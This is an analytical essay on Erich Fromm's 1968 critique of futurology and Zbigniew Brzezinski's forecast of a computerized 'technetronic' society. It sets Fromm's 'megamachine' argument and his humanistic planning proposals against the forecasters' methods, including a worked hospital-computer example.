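# Erich Fromm's critique of technocratic futurology and the "technetronic" society

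## The 1960s forecasts of a computerized society

Erich Fromm (1900–1980) was a German-born psychoanalyst and social critic who drew on Freud and Marx. He moved to the United States in 1934 and reached a wide audience with *Escape from Freedom* (1941), about why people submit to authoritarian movements, and *The Sane Society* (1955), about the mental health of prosperous industrial countries. In *The Revolution of Hope* (1968), he responded to the then-fashionable forecasts that computers would soon reorganize social life. He objected that the forecasters projected technical trends without asking what is good for people.

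This kind of forecasting was called futurology, or futurism. Utopias and popular prophecy were much older, but in the 1960s research institutes and academics began to forecast society's future as regular work. The postwar boom was an important reason. The historian Patrick Vaughan's article *Between Two Ages* (2020) describes an America where economists promised permanent growth, the space race funded laboratories, and the computer industry advanced every year. The Cold War added urgency, since the communist states claimed to know where history was heading and the Soviet satellite Sputnik (1957) had made some Americans fear they might be right. The approach of the year 2000 also drew interest, and *Time* estimated in a book review that two out of three living Americans would see it.

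Much of the money came from institutions with a practical interest in planning ahead. The RAND Corporation had grown through Air Force contracts. The Hudson Institute, which the physicist and nuclear strategist Herman Kahn founded after leaving RAND, worked for government and business and published its projections in a *Corporate Environment Study*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000 under the sociologist Daniel Bell and published its work as *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) in its journal, *Daedalus*. The readership went well beyond planners. News magazines covered the field, and a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* discussed the commission's volume at length, finding it disappointing overall but praising Bell's own essays.

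### How the forecasters worked

According to Time's essay *The Futurists*, the basic tool was extrapolation, which meant assuming that a trend would continue. In *The Year 2000*, a RAND paper, Brownlee Haydon (1967) applied this method to the life expectancy of American men, which had risen from about 46 years at the start of the century to 65 by 1950. At that rate, he told his audience, those between 40 and 50 could probably expect to see the next century.

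Forecasters supplemented straight-line extrapolation with other methods. Some built computer models of an industry or a country to see how the variables interacted. Researchers using RAND's Delphi method put the same questions to a range of experts several times. Kahn wrote scenarios, which were imagined sequences of events leading to different futures.

Kahn and his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener combined these in *The Year 2000* (1967). In a survey of long-range forecasting, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) counts the book among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener began with the "basic, long-term multifold trend", a set of developments that had occurred together in Western societies for centuries, including the accumulation of scientific knowledge and the growth of cities, affluence and education. They projected the trend to 2000, assuming that nothing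 would upset their expectations. This "surprise-free" projection produced a "standard world". They then imagined variations on it, in which the world was more integrated, more inward-looking or in greater disarray, and wrote scenarios to show how each might come about.

Kahn and Wiener projected that American output per head would rise from about $3,600 in 1965 to about $10,000 in 2000, in 1965 dollars. The projection depends heavily on one assumption, growth of roughly 3 percent a year. At 2 percent, the 2000 figure would be about $7,200, and at 4 percent about $14,200. Forecasters then sorted countries into types by such income figures. Howard Parsons (1969), in *Technology and Humanism*, quotes a prediction that by 2000 some 40 percent of the world's people would live in advanced industrial or "postindustrial" societies, the latter being those where services and theoretical knowledge matter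 more than factories.

Kahn and Wiener used the surprise-free world as a baseline for thinking about departures from it, and they subtitled the book "A Framework for Speculation". They did not present it as the most likely future, since a third of a century without surprises would itself be surprising. One major departure would be nuclear war. The host of a public talk by Kahn on *The Year 2000* repeated his calculation that a one-in-fifty chance of nuclear war, which must mean one in fifty each year, becomes an even chance by 2000. This is correct, since 1 − 0.98³³ is about 0.49. Kahn considered that risk too great to bear, so he treated this forecast as a reason to change course.

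Bell made a similar case for forecasting. In a passage that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences reproduces alongside the *Daedalus* issue, he argues that a society that foresees a problem still has choices, whereas usually "problems descend upon us unnoticed and demand an immediate response." The forecasters also had doubts about their craft, and the same issue includes Fred Iklé's paper "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?"

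### Brzezinski's technetronic society

In a television interview in June 1968, Fromm singled out the forecast of Zbigniew Brzezinski (1928–2017), a member of Bell's commission. Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser, was then a professor at Columbia University and a specialist on the communist world. His article "America in the Technetronic Age" appeared in the monthly *Encounter* in January 1968, and a German translation, *Amerika im technetronischen Zeitalter* (Brzezinski 1968), followed in May.

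Brzezinski opens by arguing that the French and Bolshevik revolutions redistributed power and property but left life much the same for most people. He predicts that the change now beginning will alter individual existence itself, and that by 2000 Robespierre and Lenin will seem like mild reformers. In his view, this change needs no leaders or doctrine because it comes from science and technology. Vaughan shows that the argument also served a Cold War purpose, since Brzezinski held that the United States, not the communist bloc, was undergoing the only real revolution of the time.

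Brzezinski coined "technetronic" from "technology" and "electronics" to describe a society in which these forces, especially computers and communications, shape culture, psychology, social life and the economy. He considers it a new kind of society because of how people use knowledge. Industrial society used technical knowledge mainly to improve production and noticed the social consequences afterwards, he argues, while in the technetronic society such knowledge quickly and directly affects nearly every part of life. Because computers can work out very complicated interactions and drugs can influence behaviour, people can deliberately control more than before, and they come under pressure to do so. Brzezinski then sets out ten contrasts with industrial society.

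Brzezinski expects services to overtake industry as employers and automation to replace the individual machine operator. Disputes shift from unemployment and minimum welfare to security, holidays, profit-sharing and skills that go out of date. The typical worker is fairly secure but potentially aimless, and his psychological well-being becomes a growing problem. Further ahead, Brzezinski expects leisure to be the rule and active work the privilege of the most talented. Spectator sport and television may then serve as an opium for the masses, who see less and less purpose in their lives, while the elite has no spare time.

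Industrial societies had to overcome illiteracy and open the schools. In the forecast society, advanced training is available to almost anyone with basic ability, and the main problem in education is finding talent and using it well. People study for longer and come back for refresher courses. The university, once an ivory tower, becomes a "think tank" and a constant source of political planning.

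This makes knowledge a means of gaining power. The rich had displaced the landed aristocracy, and political leaders now challenge the rich, drawing in people with special skills as they do so. Meanwhile, government, the military, science and industry become so entangled that economic power is no longer identified with recognizable individuals such as Henry Ford, and the individual feels dispensable. Brzezinski told the *New York Times* in 1968, in a remark that Vaughan quotes, that a strike by the engineers and programmers around Boston would have an immediate political effect, whereas if he and his colleagues dropped dead, there would be big obituaries but no social effect.

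Brzezinski argues that the upheaval of industrialization bred ideologies, which offer total answers, and that a pragmatic, problem-solving approach to politics gains ground as it becomes possible to reduce social conflicts to measurable quantities. Citizens already have the vote, and the question becomes how they can take a real part in decisions that seem too complicated and remote. He is concerned about a tendency for magnetic personalities to gather millions of unorganized followers by using the latest communications to manipulate feelings and steer thought.

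Brzezinski argues that America is entering this society first because it leads in the education, computing and research that produce it. About 40 percent of its young people have access to higher education. About three quarters of the world's computers operate there, and by one estimate 80 percent of the scientific and technical discoveries of recent decades were American. He says the country has four times as many scientists and research workers as the European Economic Community and three and a half times as many as the Soviet Union. Scientists emigrate to America and seldom leave, so he expects the lead to grow. He thinks other countries can see their own future in the United States, both good and bad, including space flights, electric toothbrushes, air conditioning and air pollution.

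He names two main dangers, fragmentation and excessive control. He says many Americans already feel less free, and he connects this with a loss of purpose, since freedom implies choice and action requires a goal. If the transition brings no personal satisfaction, people may withdraw from public life altogether. He also expects the means of control to grow enormously. Officials will soon be able to watch a citizen almost continuously and call up a complete file on his health and private life. Power will pass to those who hold information and can correlate it fastest, and institutions built to detect crises in advance could encourage a drift toward technocratic dictatorship. By the end of the century, society will face even harder questions about biochemical thought control, genetic experiments, and the social and political status of machines that think like people. He thinks machines that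 surpass people are possible in the next century, though he says one hardly dares ask what should happen then.

He expects income per head in the underdeveloped world to fall from roughly one twenty-fifth of the American level to about one thirtieth by 2000, while television and radio make the difference impossible to ignore.

But Brzezinski also sees grounds for moderate optimism. Computers could let local authorities make more decisions without losing national coordination. Robots could free millions of people from work they dislike, and greater wealth and education could revive interest in culture. He describes the country as becoming a meritocratic democracy, which respects the popular will but gives people of special intellectual ability a growing role in the main institutions.

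Brzezinski therefore argues that society needs objective criteria for selecting its most gifted members and the best possible means of training them. He thinks anyone in a sufficiently responsible post should return to study for two years in every ten, and he imagines a constitutional rule requiring a president-elect to spend at least a year updating his education. In foreign policy, he wants America to make spreading scientific and technical knowledge one of its chief tasks and to send out ambassadors who can talk to intellectuals. He ends by proposing a world congress on the technetronic and philosophical problems of the coming age, because no society, however advanced, can decide alone what kind of human life is worth securing. The article thus raises the question of ends last and leaves it to the congress.

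### The revision of 1970

Two years later, Brzezinski (1970) expanded the article into a book, *Between Two Ages*. In it he denies that he is practising "futurology" and says he aims to make sense of present trends. He reports that the article caused considerable controversy and that he has significantly revised some of his views after constructive criticism from colleagues.

Some of the book's revisions to the article are small but significant. The article had asserted that human conduct would become less spontaneous and more "programmable", while the book says only that "some argue" this. The tenth contrast, which had dealt with pubs, television and drugs, now says that a growing number of citizens, especially the young, will treat the quality of life as a moral imperative. The evidence of American superiority also changes. The American share of the world's computers rises slightly, to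 79 percent, but the numbers of research staff are now close to equal, at about 1.16 million Americans and more than a million Soviets.

The larger change is the weight he gives to values. He now writes that science makes values more relevant, since people who can direct social change must decide in what direction. He faults his own country for neglecting this question: "Intellectual power is mobilized to answer 'how?' but not to ask 'why?'" He says society's most imperative task is to define a framework that gives technological change humane ends. He also sharpens the warning about control, describing an elite that would claim power because of its scientific know-how and would not hesitate to use surveillance and manipulate public behaviour.

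He still expects more planning, with the planner eventually replacing the lawyer as the key social legislator. As a safeguard, he proposes "participatory pluralism", which combines national coordination with local decisions and divides the work between public and private bodies. National and local councils of scientists, clergy and other social groups would examine the cultural and psychological effects of new technologies. He hopes that a "rational humanism" will emerge from the quarrel between people who distrust technology and people who merely manage it.

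Brzezinski does not reply to Fromm in the chapters on America's transition and future, where a reply would belong. He argues there with the New Left and attacks the philosopher Herbert Marcuse by name. He mentions Fromm in a reference note on another subject, as someone the Polish philosopher Adam Schaff thanked for improving his understanding of Marxism.

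## Fromm's objections to the technetronic society

Fromm worked out his answer to the forecasters over several months in 1968. A first version appeared in the Mexican newspaper *El Nacional* on 4 March as *Hacia el año 2000* (Fromm 1968), Spanish for "Toward the Year 2000", the title of the volume by Bell's commission. On 11 June he discussed the argument at length with the journalist Edwin Newman on NBC's series *Speaking Freely*, and the transcript came out decades later as *Is man alive?* (Fromm 2012). *The Revolution of Hope* followed on 16 October (Kirkus Reviews 1968). Most of the argument stayed the same, but Fromm changed one important step between March and June.

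The newspaper article opens by comparing the year 2000 with the year 1000. Fromm writes that people then also expected radical change, but in spiritual values and salvation. His contemporaries looked forward to cars and washing machines for everyone, jets that cross the Atlantic in an hour, trips to the stars, and a pill that gives serenity without side effects. Fromm saw two dangers in this technical progress. The first, which many people already feared, was that nuclear weapons would keep the year 2000 from arriving. The second, which fewer had noticed, was a society so bureaucratized and mechanized that the individual becomes a worthless part of it.

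### The second industrial revolution and the megamachine

Fromm's account of how such a society arises starts with the computer. He told Newman that in the first industrial revolution, steam, oil, electricity and atomic energy replaced the physical energy of animals and people. In the second, which was just beginning, computers were taking over thinking, which had been "the privilege of man". Fromm agreed with Brzezinski about the scale of this change. He thought it might make the French and Russian revolutions look like "just ripples of history", which is close to Brzezinski's remark about Robespierre and Lenin.

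In March Fromm had also contrasted the purposes of the two revolutions. In his view, the older machines served human needs, because people wanted to produce more to live better, while the new electronics allow a society to organize itself so completely that it becomes a machine. This view of the first revolution is too favorable, since nineteenth-century mills also made people work at the machine's pace. Fromm did not repeat the contrast in the interview.

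The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan (1968), who reviewed the book, thought Fromm was wrong to treat the computer as a further stage of mechanization, because electric information had been displacing nineteenth-century hardware for fifty years. This objection affects Fromm's historical account more than his argument. Fromm worries about how completely a society coordinates its members, which it can do with electronic systems as well as mechanical ones.

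Fromm called the result the "megamachine", a term he took from *The Myth of the Machine* by Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology and cities. A megamachine is a society that controls people so completely that each of them functions as one of its parts. Mumford traced the first megamachines to ancient Egypt and Babylonia. In Fromm's retelling, those states built enormous monuments with hardly any tools because they coordinated everyone in one direction, including "their brains, their feelings, their thinking".

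In the newspaper article, the pyramid builders serve only as a warning about what can happen to the individual. In the interview, Fromm added that the Egyptian elite at least knew what it wanted. It had an artistic plan with religious and metaphysical ideas behind it, and people still enjoy the result 4,000 years later. "Our elite, I think, has no plan and no vision," Fromm said.

Newman asked whether somebody was consciously programming Americans. Fromm said no, because the programming follows from the logic of the machine itself. *Hacia el año 2000* argues that people obey this program because they accept its principles without question, as their highest values. This left Fromm some room for hope, since people can come to doubt their values.

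### The two programming principles

In March Fromm listed three principles: maximum production, maximum consumption and minimum human friction. By June he listed two: that whatever is technically possible ought to be done, and that efficiency should be maximized. Biancoli (1988), in *Erich Fromm and Technology*, finds the same two in *The Revolution of Hope*, where the demand for efficiency also covers production. Fromm now treated the removal of friction as a consequence of efficiency and discussed consumption as an effect on people. The rule about technical possibility was new, and it is the part of his argument most relevant to forecasting.

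Suppose a forecaster announces that by 2000 drugs will be able to alter personality. A society could still welcome, restrict or ban such drugs. But if people also believe that whatever is possible ought to be done, they will treat the forecast as an instruction and set about developing the drugs, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. The forecaster can rely on this rule without stating it or even being aware of it, simply by slipping from "this will be possible" to "this will happen". The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan had described the same rule as "can implies ought".

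Fromm thought the logic of technical progress had become the highest authority on what to do, and he gave space travel and the most devastating weapons as examples. In his view, this logic had displaced an older tradition that people ought to do what helps them live and grow, or what is true or beautiful.

Brzezinski, one of the forecasters, did not endorse this rule. His article says that society will have to limit the use of its new powers over minds and genes. But he describes something very like the rule in operation. He writes that transport gets faster mainly through the momentum of technology, and that people find they have no choice but to use the extra speed, either to keep up with others or because they think they will get more done.

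Competition, which Fromm passed over in the interview, may lead people to adopt a technique without believing that they ought to. A government that considers a weapon monstrous may still build it because a rival will. If competition is a major cause of such decisions, getting people to question their values will not be enough to prevent them.

Fromm argued that maximum efficiency leads to "minimal individuality". In his view, a workplace, hospital, school or university seems more efficient the more it reduces people to numbers and makes them alike, because it can then deal with them in masses and avoid the friction that individuality causes. But he doubted that this really works. He thought American organizations were quite inefficient because bored employees held back energy they could have put into their work.

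If he was right about that, the principle fails by its own standard. But his remark also weakens the link he had just drawn, because a manager who cared only about efficiency would then have a reason to make work more interesting and leave more room for individuals.

Biancoli defends the objection by arguing that maximum efficiency and maximum production each take account of only one sector of life. A decision can therefore be perfectly logical within that sector and still be unreasonable, because reason, as he defines it, unites thought and feeling. This argument does not depend on whether bored people work badly. He thinks the narrowness of these goals explains many of the ecological disasters of his time.

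### Bored consumers and the man-like computer

Fromm thought the effects on people were already visible. He spoke of a "pathology of normalcy", a disorder so widespread that people take it for health. He told Newman that many Americans felt bored, lonely and anxious but did not dare to notice, because a good job candidate is not supposed to feel that way. They took pills to excite themselves and others to calm down, and they saved all the time they could but then did not know what to do with it.

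Fromm explained why consumption does not cure boredom in *Political Radicalism in the United States and Its Critique* (Fromm 1990), a passage he wrote for chapter 3 of the book but did not publish. He described a "boredom-preventing industry" that sells cigarettes, liquor, films, television and cars. These goods only keep the boredom from becoming conscious, and the customer stays bored and goes on consuming. Fromm called this type of person *homo consumens*, someone whose only aim is to have and use more.

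When Newman asked for evidence, Fromm said that his patients were too few to prove much. He relied on years of lecturing around the country, the faces in his audiences, and letters. He guessed that half the population dimly sensed that something was wrong, but admitted he had no figures. He also pointed to the student movement and to Senator Eugene McCarthy's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination, which opposed the Vietnam War and which Fromm supported. *Fromm Denounces Today’s U.S. Computerized Society* (Hurschmann 1968), a student newspaper report, describes him presenting McCarthy in May as a possible solution to the "megamachine" society.

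Fromm told Newman that McCarthy's campaign was "the proof", but this is far too strong, since people could support McCarthy simply because they wanted the war to end. The idea of unconscious boredom also makes Fromm's claim hard to refute, because he can say that people who seem content have hidden their boredom from themselves.

He also blamed this condition for violence. He argued that people who are physically alive but cannot take part in life come to resent it, and that destroying life "requires nothing but a pistol". Newman replied that if violence had existed under every form of society, the modern machine could hardly be the cause. Fromm answered that some tribes and periods had been much less violent than others, and that each case needed concrete study. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves his explanation of American violence as a conjecture.

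Fromm's remarks on computers that resemble people are part of this psychological argument. The Random musings blog post *Erich Fromm on the Quest for AI (1968)* reprints the passage from *The Revolution of Hope* in which he writes that people treat technical progress as the highest value partly because they overrate the intellect, but mostly because they are emotionally attracted to what is mechanical and not alive. He calls the extreme form of this attraction "necrophilia", meaning an attraction to death and decay. According to Fromm, people with milder forms prefer gadgets to living beings and bureaucratic methods to spontaneous ones because they fear what they cannot control.

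The idea of a computer that thinks and feels just as humans do was becoming popular among some scientists and the public, and Fromm considers this one symptom of the attraction. In a footnote, he quotes the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who expected people to manufacture computers "completely undistinguishable from human beings produced in the usual manner", and adds an exclamation mark. He also quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who saw no reason to suppose that machines have "any limitations not shared by man". Wooldridge's statement fits the charge well, but Minsky denies only that machines face a special limit and does not predict a machine that feels.

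Fromm leaves open whether anyone could build a humanlike computer. He asks why the idea attracts people at a time when nothing seems more important than making existing human beings more rational and peace-loving, and he suspects that the attraction is often "a flight from life". He does not object to computers themselves, which he thinks can enhance life in many ways. Humanlike robots belong to the future, if anywhere, he notes, but there are already people who act like robots. Once most people are like robots, he writes, building robots like them will be no problem.

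Fromm's diagnosis of motives cannot show that Wooldridge or Minsky was wrong, and he does not say that it can. It is also a weak explanation, because scientists might want to build a man-like machine out of curiosity, to understand the mind, or to make money. Fromm cites an unpublished questionnaire study by his colleague Michael Maccoby that found both life-loving and death-loving attitudes in various populations. But he does not report that people who liked the idea of a man-like computer also scored high on the death-loving side, which would have supported his case.

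### Whether Fromm read Brzezinski fairly

In the interview, Fromm used "megamachine" and "technotronic society" (the transcript's spelling) interchangeably. He found Brzezinski less profound than Mumford but very intelligent and intuitive about what was going on. He read out the sentence on magnetic personalities and called it "a very good definition".

Fromm objected to what he took to be Brzezinski's resignation. According to Fromm, Brzezinski believed that "we are in it, nothing can be changed", and that people could only make the best of it. Fromm thought this was soothing talk. He saw the same pessimism in the Maoist left, which held that American society was dead and that nobody could do anything within it.

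Newman had read the article and questioned this account twice. He first pointed out that Brzezinski places America on the verge of the new society, while Fromm says that it is already there. Fromm replied that, as he remembered it, Brzezinski says "we are beginning to" and that we cannot stop the development. The article's opening fits Newman's reading, since it places the world on the eve of a metamorphosis. But Brzezinski then says that America is in the middle of the transition, and later that technetronics dominates American life but not yet that of any other nation, so Fromm's recollection is fair for the United States.

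Newman's other, more damaging challenge was to Fromm's claim that, according to Brzezinski, America might have to defend itself against the rest of the world with thermonuclear or even more lethal weapons, though other means would be preferable. Newman thought this was not in the article but did not pursue the point.

Fromm was wrong to take Brzezinski's article as the peak of the idea that "sheer force" can guide relations with other countries. Brzezinski does expect the most advanced states to possess ever deadlier arms, including neutron bombs, nerve gases and "death rays". He thinks that probably only the two superpowers will have the full range, and that these weapons may force a certain stability on the world. But he doubts that this can become a secure system while the two are rivals. He adds that neither military power nor wealth can directly overcome the growing division of mankind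 in thought and character, and that power can at best contain or moderate a potential worldwide civil war.

Fromm could have made a better complaint about the same page, where Brzezinski remarks that one or more small nations may suffer total nuclear annihilation before the moral shock makes stronger international control possible. The remark has much the same tone as the writing Fromm criticizes later in the interview, when he describes a "low-grade schizophrenia", a split between thought and feeling, and gives the example of authors who discuss whether 80 million American deaths would be acceptable. He names none of them, though the description fits the kind of work on nuclear war that had made Kahn famous.

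Fromm also accuses Brzezinski of fatalism. Brzezinski does write as if the new society were certain to arrive, saying that the developed world's leap into a reality more remote from the present than the present is from an Indian village seems unavoidable. But he does not say that people can change nothing about it. He treats it as an open question whether the individual can coexist with science and whether democratic institutions can adapt fast enough without losing their democratic character. He quotes the biologist Hudson Hoagland's remark that people have never really tried to create a better society deliberately, and calls it urgent to do so. He ends by calling for a worldwide discussion of values.

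Fromm was right that Brzezinski thought nobody could stop the development, but wrong that Brzezinski thought nothing could be changed. The confusion comes from treating "megamachine" and "technetronic society" as synonyms. A megamachine has by definition absorbed the individual, whereas Brzezinski treats excessive control only as a danger of the technetronic society. Fromm was also closer to Brzezinski on this point than he suggested, because he did not want to stop the computers either. "Nobody wants to get rid of the machine," he told Newman.

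Fromm objected more to Brzezinski's attitude toward the forecast than to the forecast itself. Fromm's own forecast was at least as dark. He compared America to a patient on the critical list and thought it perhaps even probable that the country was heading for the megamachine. He also saw a great probability of nuclear war. But he said that nobody decides to do nothing when doctors give a patient a 15 percent chance, and he complained that people treat politics like betting on a horse. *Erich Fromm on Hope and Hopelessness* (2025) quotes a passage from the book in which he writes that hope is "neither passive waiting" nor an attempt to force what cannot happen.

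Other critics accused Brzezinski of wanting experts to change a good deal, which is hard to reconcile with fatalism. Chomsky (1969), in *The Menace of Liberal Scholarship*, read the *Encounter* article as an ideology that justifies power for a new elite of experts. He quoted its account of intellectuals who become "house-ideologues for those in power", but left out a footnote in which Brzezinski warns that universities could turn into an industry like any other, with concern for power and prestige driving out the disinterested search for truth. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1971) summed up the solutions in *Between Two Ages* as more expertise, more technology and more manipulation.

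## Planning from human needs instead of trends

Fromm thought that protest alone achieves little. In the passage he left out of *The Revolution of Hope*, he argued that people change only if they have hope, that hope requires a vision, and that they can have a vision only if somebody shows them alternatives. His own alternative was a different way of planning, in which a society would first decide what helps people to develop and then choose the techniques that serve this.

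### Norms before feasibility

In predictive planning, the planner projects a trend, treats the result as given and prepares for it. Normative planning starts from goals. The planner still needs forecasts to see what will happen if nobody acts, but they no longer determine what to do.

The social scientist Fred Emery described a similar contrast in *The Next Thirty Years* (1967), using two terms from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. "Adaptation" means responding to circumstances as they emerge. "Directive correlation" is wider, because it also includes acting on the environment to influence which circumstances emerge.

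In *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"* (1967), published at the System Development Corporation, a Californian computing firm with roots in RAND, Hasan Ozbekhan proposed that planners first establish norms and then assess feasibility in their light. He expected this to free policy from "expediency", or doing what the available means make easy, and let people judge it by its "relevance" to ends they have chosen. His title names the rule that became the first of Fromm's two programming principles.

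Fromm probably took the rule from Ozbekhan, since he stated it to Newman in nearly the same words, though without naming a source. He also agreed with Ozbekhan that the choice of ends comes first, and added that the ends come from knowledge of human nature. He called this humanistic planning and reused the name as the title of an essay (Fromm 1970).

The forecasters also considered norms. The contents of the *Daedalus* issue on the year 2000 include a working session on "The Need for Normative Statements", but it comes after the sessions on forecasting and on four possible futures, whereas Fromm wanted norms to come first.

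### Values drawn from the human situation

In a 1957 address at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published as *Values, Psychology and Human Existence* (Fromm 1959), Fromm had argued that psychology can supply the norms. In the typescript, he wrote that *only* knowledge of the human situation can lead to objectively valid values. He dropped the "only" in print, so he no longer ruled out other ways of reaching such values.

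Fromm calls values "objective" if they are valid for all human beings, not because they exist apart from people. He argues that other animals live in a unity with nature that instinct regulates. People have reason and imagination, so they know that they are separate, weak and going to die, and nobody could bear this without finding new ties. Fromm derives five needs from this situation. Everyone must satisfy them to stay sane, but each can be satisfied in better or worse ways.

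| Need | Worse answers, according to Fromm | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to others | Submission or domination | Love, which unites people and leaves each one's integrity intact |
| Transcendence, or being more than a passive creature | Destruction | Creating children, ideas, art or goods |
| Rootedness | Clinging to mother, blood and soil | Solidarity with other people and with nature |
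| A sense of identity | Conformity to a clan, a nation or the crowd | Developing one's own powers |
| A frame of orientation and an object of devotion | Illusions, such as faith in the destiny of one's race | A picture of the world that rests on reason |

Fromm derives values from human needs by comparing the ways people try to meet them. He argues that people who seek union through power never have enough of it and come to depend on those they dominate. Destruction causes suffering, most of all to the destroyer. Love meets the needs for both relatedness and independence. He concludes that the good ways of meeting these needs agree with the nature of life, which is "continuous birth and growth", while the bad ones lead to stagnation and eventually death.

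This comparison is the weakest part of the argument. Fromm himself says that the worse answers also satisfy the needs, since a racist creed gives its believer an orientation and a conformist stays sane. The needs alone therefore cannot show which answer is good, so he has to add growth as a standard. He justifies it by the nature of life, but decay and death are part of life too. He also holds that destructiveness is rooted in human nature and can be as strong as any other passion, so growth cannot be good merely because it comes from human nature.

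The claim about suffering is a better foundation, because people who disagree about ethics could still check it. It would make Fromm's values like medical advice about what people should avoid if they want to be healthy. Most people want joy and independence, so a planner could do a lot with such values. But Fromm offers no data, and contented conformists seem to be a counterexample. Replying that they are unhappy without knowing it would raise the same problem as his idea of unconscious boredom.

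Rainer Funk, Fromm's literary executor, has defended the theory by arguing that the philosophical model of human nature and the analyst's clinical work must continually correct each other (Funk, 1982). This is reasonable, but an analyst who already accepts the model will use it to judge which patients are growing, so the clinical work may do little to correct it. In *Erich Fromm's Psychological Concept of Humanism*, Funk (2025) also points out that neurobiology and research on attachment since the psychiatrist John Bowlby have confirmed that human life depends on relationships. This supports the need for relatedness but does not show which answers to it are better. Funk also quotes Fromm's 1968 statement that the essence of man lies in "the questions, not the answers", but a planner needs at least some of the answers.

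### A hospital buys a computer

Fromm named hospitals among the organizations that turn people into numbers. An invented hospital can show which decisions his criterion would change.

Suppose the hospital is buying its first computer system and admissions have grown by 4 percent a year. Planners who project this trend expect 48 percent more patients in ten years. They want a system that will handle the load without a matching increase in beds and staff, and they measure success by patients treated per bed. So they computerize billing and bed allocation first, and they use the computer to assign nurses each day to whichever ward is fullest. Suppose the system also saves each of the 20 nurses on a shift one hour of paperwork out of eight. The time saved equals the work of two and a half nurses, and the hospital runs the shift with fewer people.

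Planners who follow Fromm begin by asking patients and nurses what they need. Patients want sleep, an explanation of their treatment and a nurse who knows them, while nurses want more time at the bedside and a say in how the ward runs. These planners computerize the nurses' paperwork before billing. They keep all 20 nurses and use the time saved for care, which gives every patient seven and a half more minutes per shift if each nurse looks after eight patients. They keep nurses with the same patients even when another ward is fuller. They also stop treating the 48 percent as fixed, since many patients might do better with nursing at home.

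Both groups would use the computer to deliver laboratory results faster, because this is efficient and patients need it. But the second plan leaves beds empty on some days while people wait longer for operations, and those waiting in pain need the hospital to treat more patients. Fromm's criterion helps planners see this conflict, but someone still has to resolve it.

### Fromm's proposals

Fromm wanted people to settle such conflicts by taking part in the decisions. He proposed to Newman that people form face-to-face groups of perhaps 50 or 100 to replace the old town meeting. The members would receive objective information, debate it without demagogic speakers and then vote. Computers could count the votes within a day. He also imagined "another lower house" based on such considered opinions, because he thought a referendum leaves too much room for demagogues. Factories, schools and universities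 could work in a similar way.

In this scheme, people make up their own minds and use the computer as an aid. Fromm worried about the opposite case. In a review for the *Kansas City Times*, Gusewelle (1968) reports Fromm's warning that decent leaders could start a nuclear war with a clear conscience because they had followed the best available evidence, their computers' advice.

Fromm also wanted to change what the economy produces. He suggested something like a food and drug act for the whole culture, which would begin with research into which needs help people grow and which are "really poisonous". The German psychiatrist Kisker (1973) describes a milder measure in the book, tax advantages for companies that make sensible products. Fromm thought neither revolution nor public ownership of industry was necessary.

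According to Gusewelle, the book also calls for workers to share in decisions at every level of industry and for consumers to revolt. In Fromm's view, shoppers who choose among dozens of nearly identical brands have only a false freedom, and they could force companies to make what they want by refusing to buy the rest. He also proposed a guaranteed income, so that nobody would have to take a job for fear of hunger. He wrote that a human being deserves at least as much as a dog or a cat, which people feed without asking it to prove anything first.

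To start this process, Fromm proposed small local groups of committed citizens, larger groups linked to them, and a national forum of prominent Americans. Kirkus Reviews calls this forum a National Council and says it was to lead a peaceful movement to influence foreign and domestic policy. Kisker adds that Fromm modelled the local groups on religious communities such as the Quakers and Methodists, and expected them to gain control of industry and government gradually, after a hard struggle.

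### The 15 percent chance and the McCarthy campaign

Fromm did not think success was likely, but he defended the attempt by comparing the country to a patient whom doctors give a 15 percent chance. Even if treatment will probably fail, the patient has little to lose by trying it, because he is likely to die without it.

Fromm's contrast with betting on a horse slightly misrepresents gamblers. At odds of ten to one, a horse with a 15 percent chance of winning brings an average profit of 65 cents per dollar bet, so a sensible gambler would back it even though it will probably lose. Fromm's complaint applies instead to people who support only likely winners.

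The argument justifies only a treatment that improves the patient's chances. It also does not help anyone choose between treatments, since a revolutionary could claim a small chance of saving the country too. Fromm did weigh the chances when he argued against revolutionaries. In the passage he left out of the book, he said that America was not in a revolutionary situation, so their methods would strengthen reactionary forces and drive away people reformers needed.

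Two years later he went further in *Prefacio Español of "The Revolution of Hope"* (Fromm 1970), writing that one cannot think in percentages or probabilities while there is a real possibility, however small, that life will triumph. This view may keep people from despair, but a planner who ignores probabilities cannot tell a promising remedy from a useless one.

Fromm wrote the book during Eugene McCarthy's presidential campaign, in which he took an active part. He put much of his hope for changing the country's course in a McCarthy presidency. In August 1968 the Democrats nominated Vice President Hubert Humphrey instead. The book came out in October, and Richard Nixon won the election in November.

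In the 1970 preface, Fromm admitted that Nixon's victory, the continuing war and a growing conservative trend had weakened the hope of that summer, but he denied that they had destroyed it. He noted that nearly 500,000 people had marched against the war in Washington and that many households were alarmed about environmental damage. He still believed the campaign had shown that a large part of the population was eager for a more humane society.

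Marching against a war is very different from forming a network of groups that meet, debate and vote. The preface does not mention anyone founding such groups or a national council. Fromm removed some parts of his last chapter that applied only to the United States and revised others, explaining that he had written the chapter rather hastily. Kisker had seen similar groups fail elsewhere in the preceding years. He blamed empty protest and their members' continuing wish to own things.

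### Who decides what people need

Planning from human needs gives a lot of power to whoever defines the needs. Emery's answer was to limit the role of the expert. He quotes a psychologist who calls his profession "the scouting party of the political process", which should offer society the full range of alternatives and leave the choice of goals to others.

Fromm's groups fit this division of labor, but his theory of values fits less easily because he holds that some choices are objectively wrong. If a well-informed group votes for bigger cars and more television, planners must either accept the vote and abandon human development as the criterion, or overrule it and be paternalistic.

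Fromm's best reply is that people need participation itself. He argues that people want what the entertainment industry offers because they are passive. Once they meet their neighbors, learn the facts, argue and have to decide, they become more active and start to want other things. This is why he called the new lower house a "constant educational process". People discover the right wants by governing themselves, so nobody has to impose them from above.

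This is a good reply to anyone who would leave the decisions to an elite. Researchers could also test its prediction that people's wants change when they share in decisions. But some groups will still vote for the cars, and then Fromm has to accept their decision. If he says they simply need more education, he is back to paternalism.

The cultural food and drug act is harder to defend in this way. A chemist can show that a dye causes disease, and people with very different ideas about how to live will accept the result. No comparable test exists for a film or a sports car. Tax advantages would at least leave people free to buy what the experts dislike.

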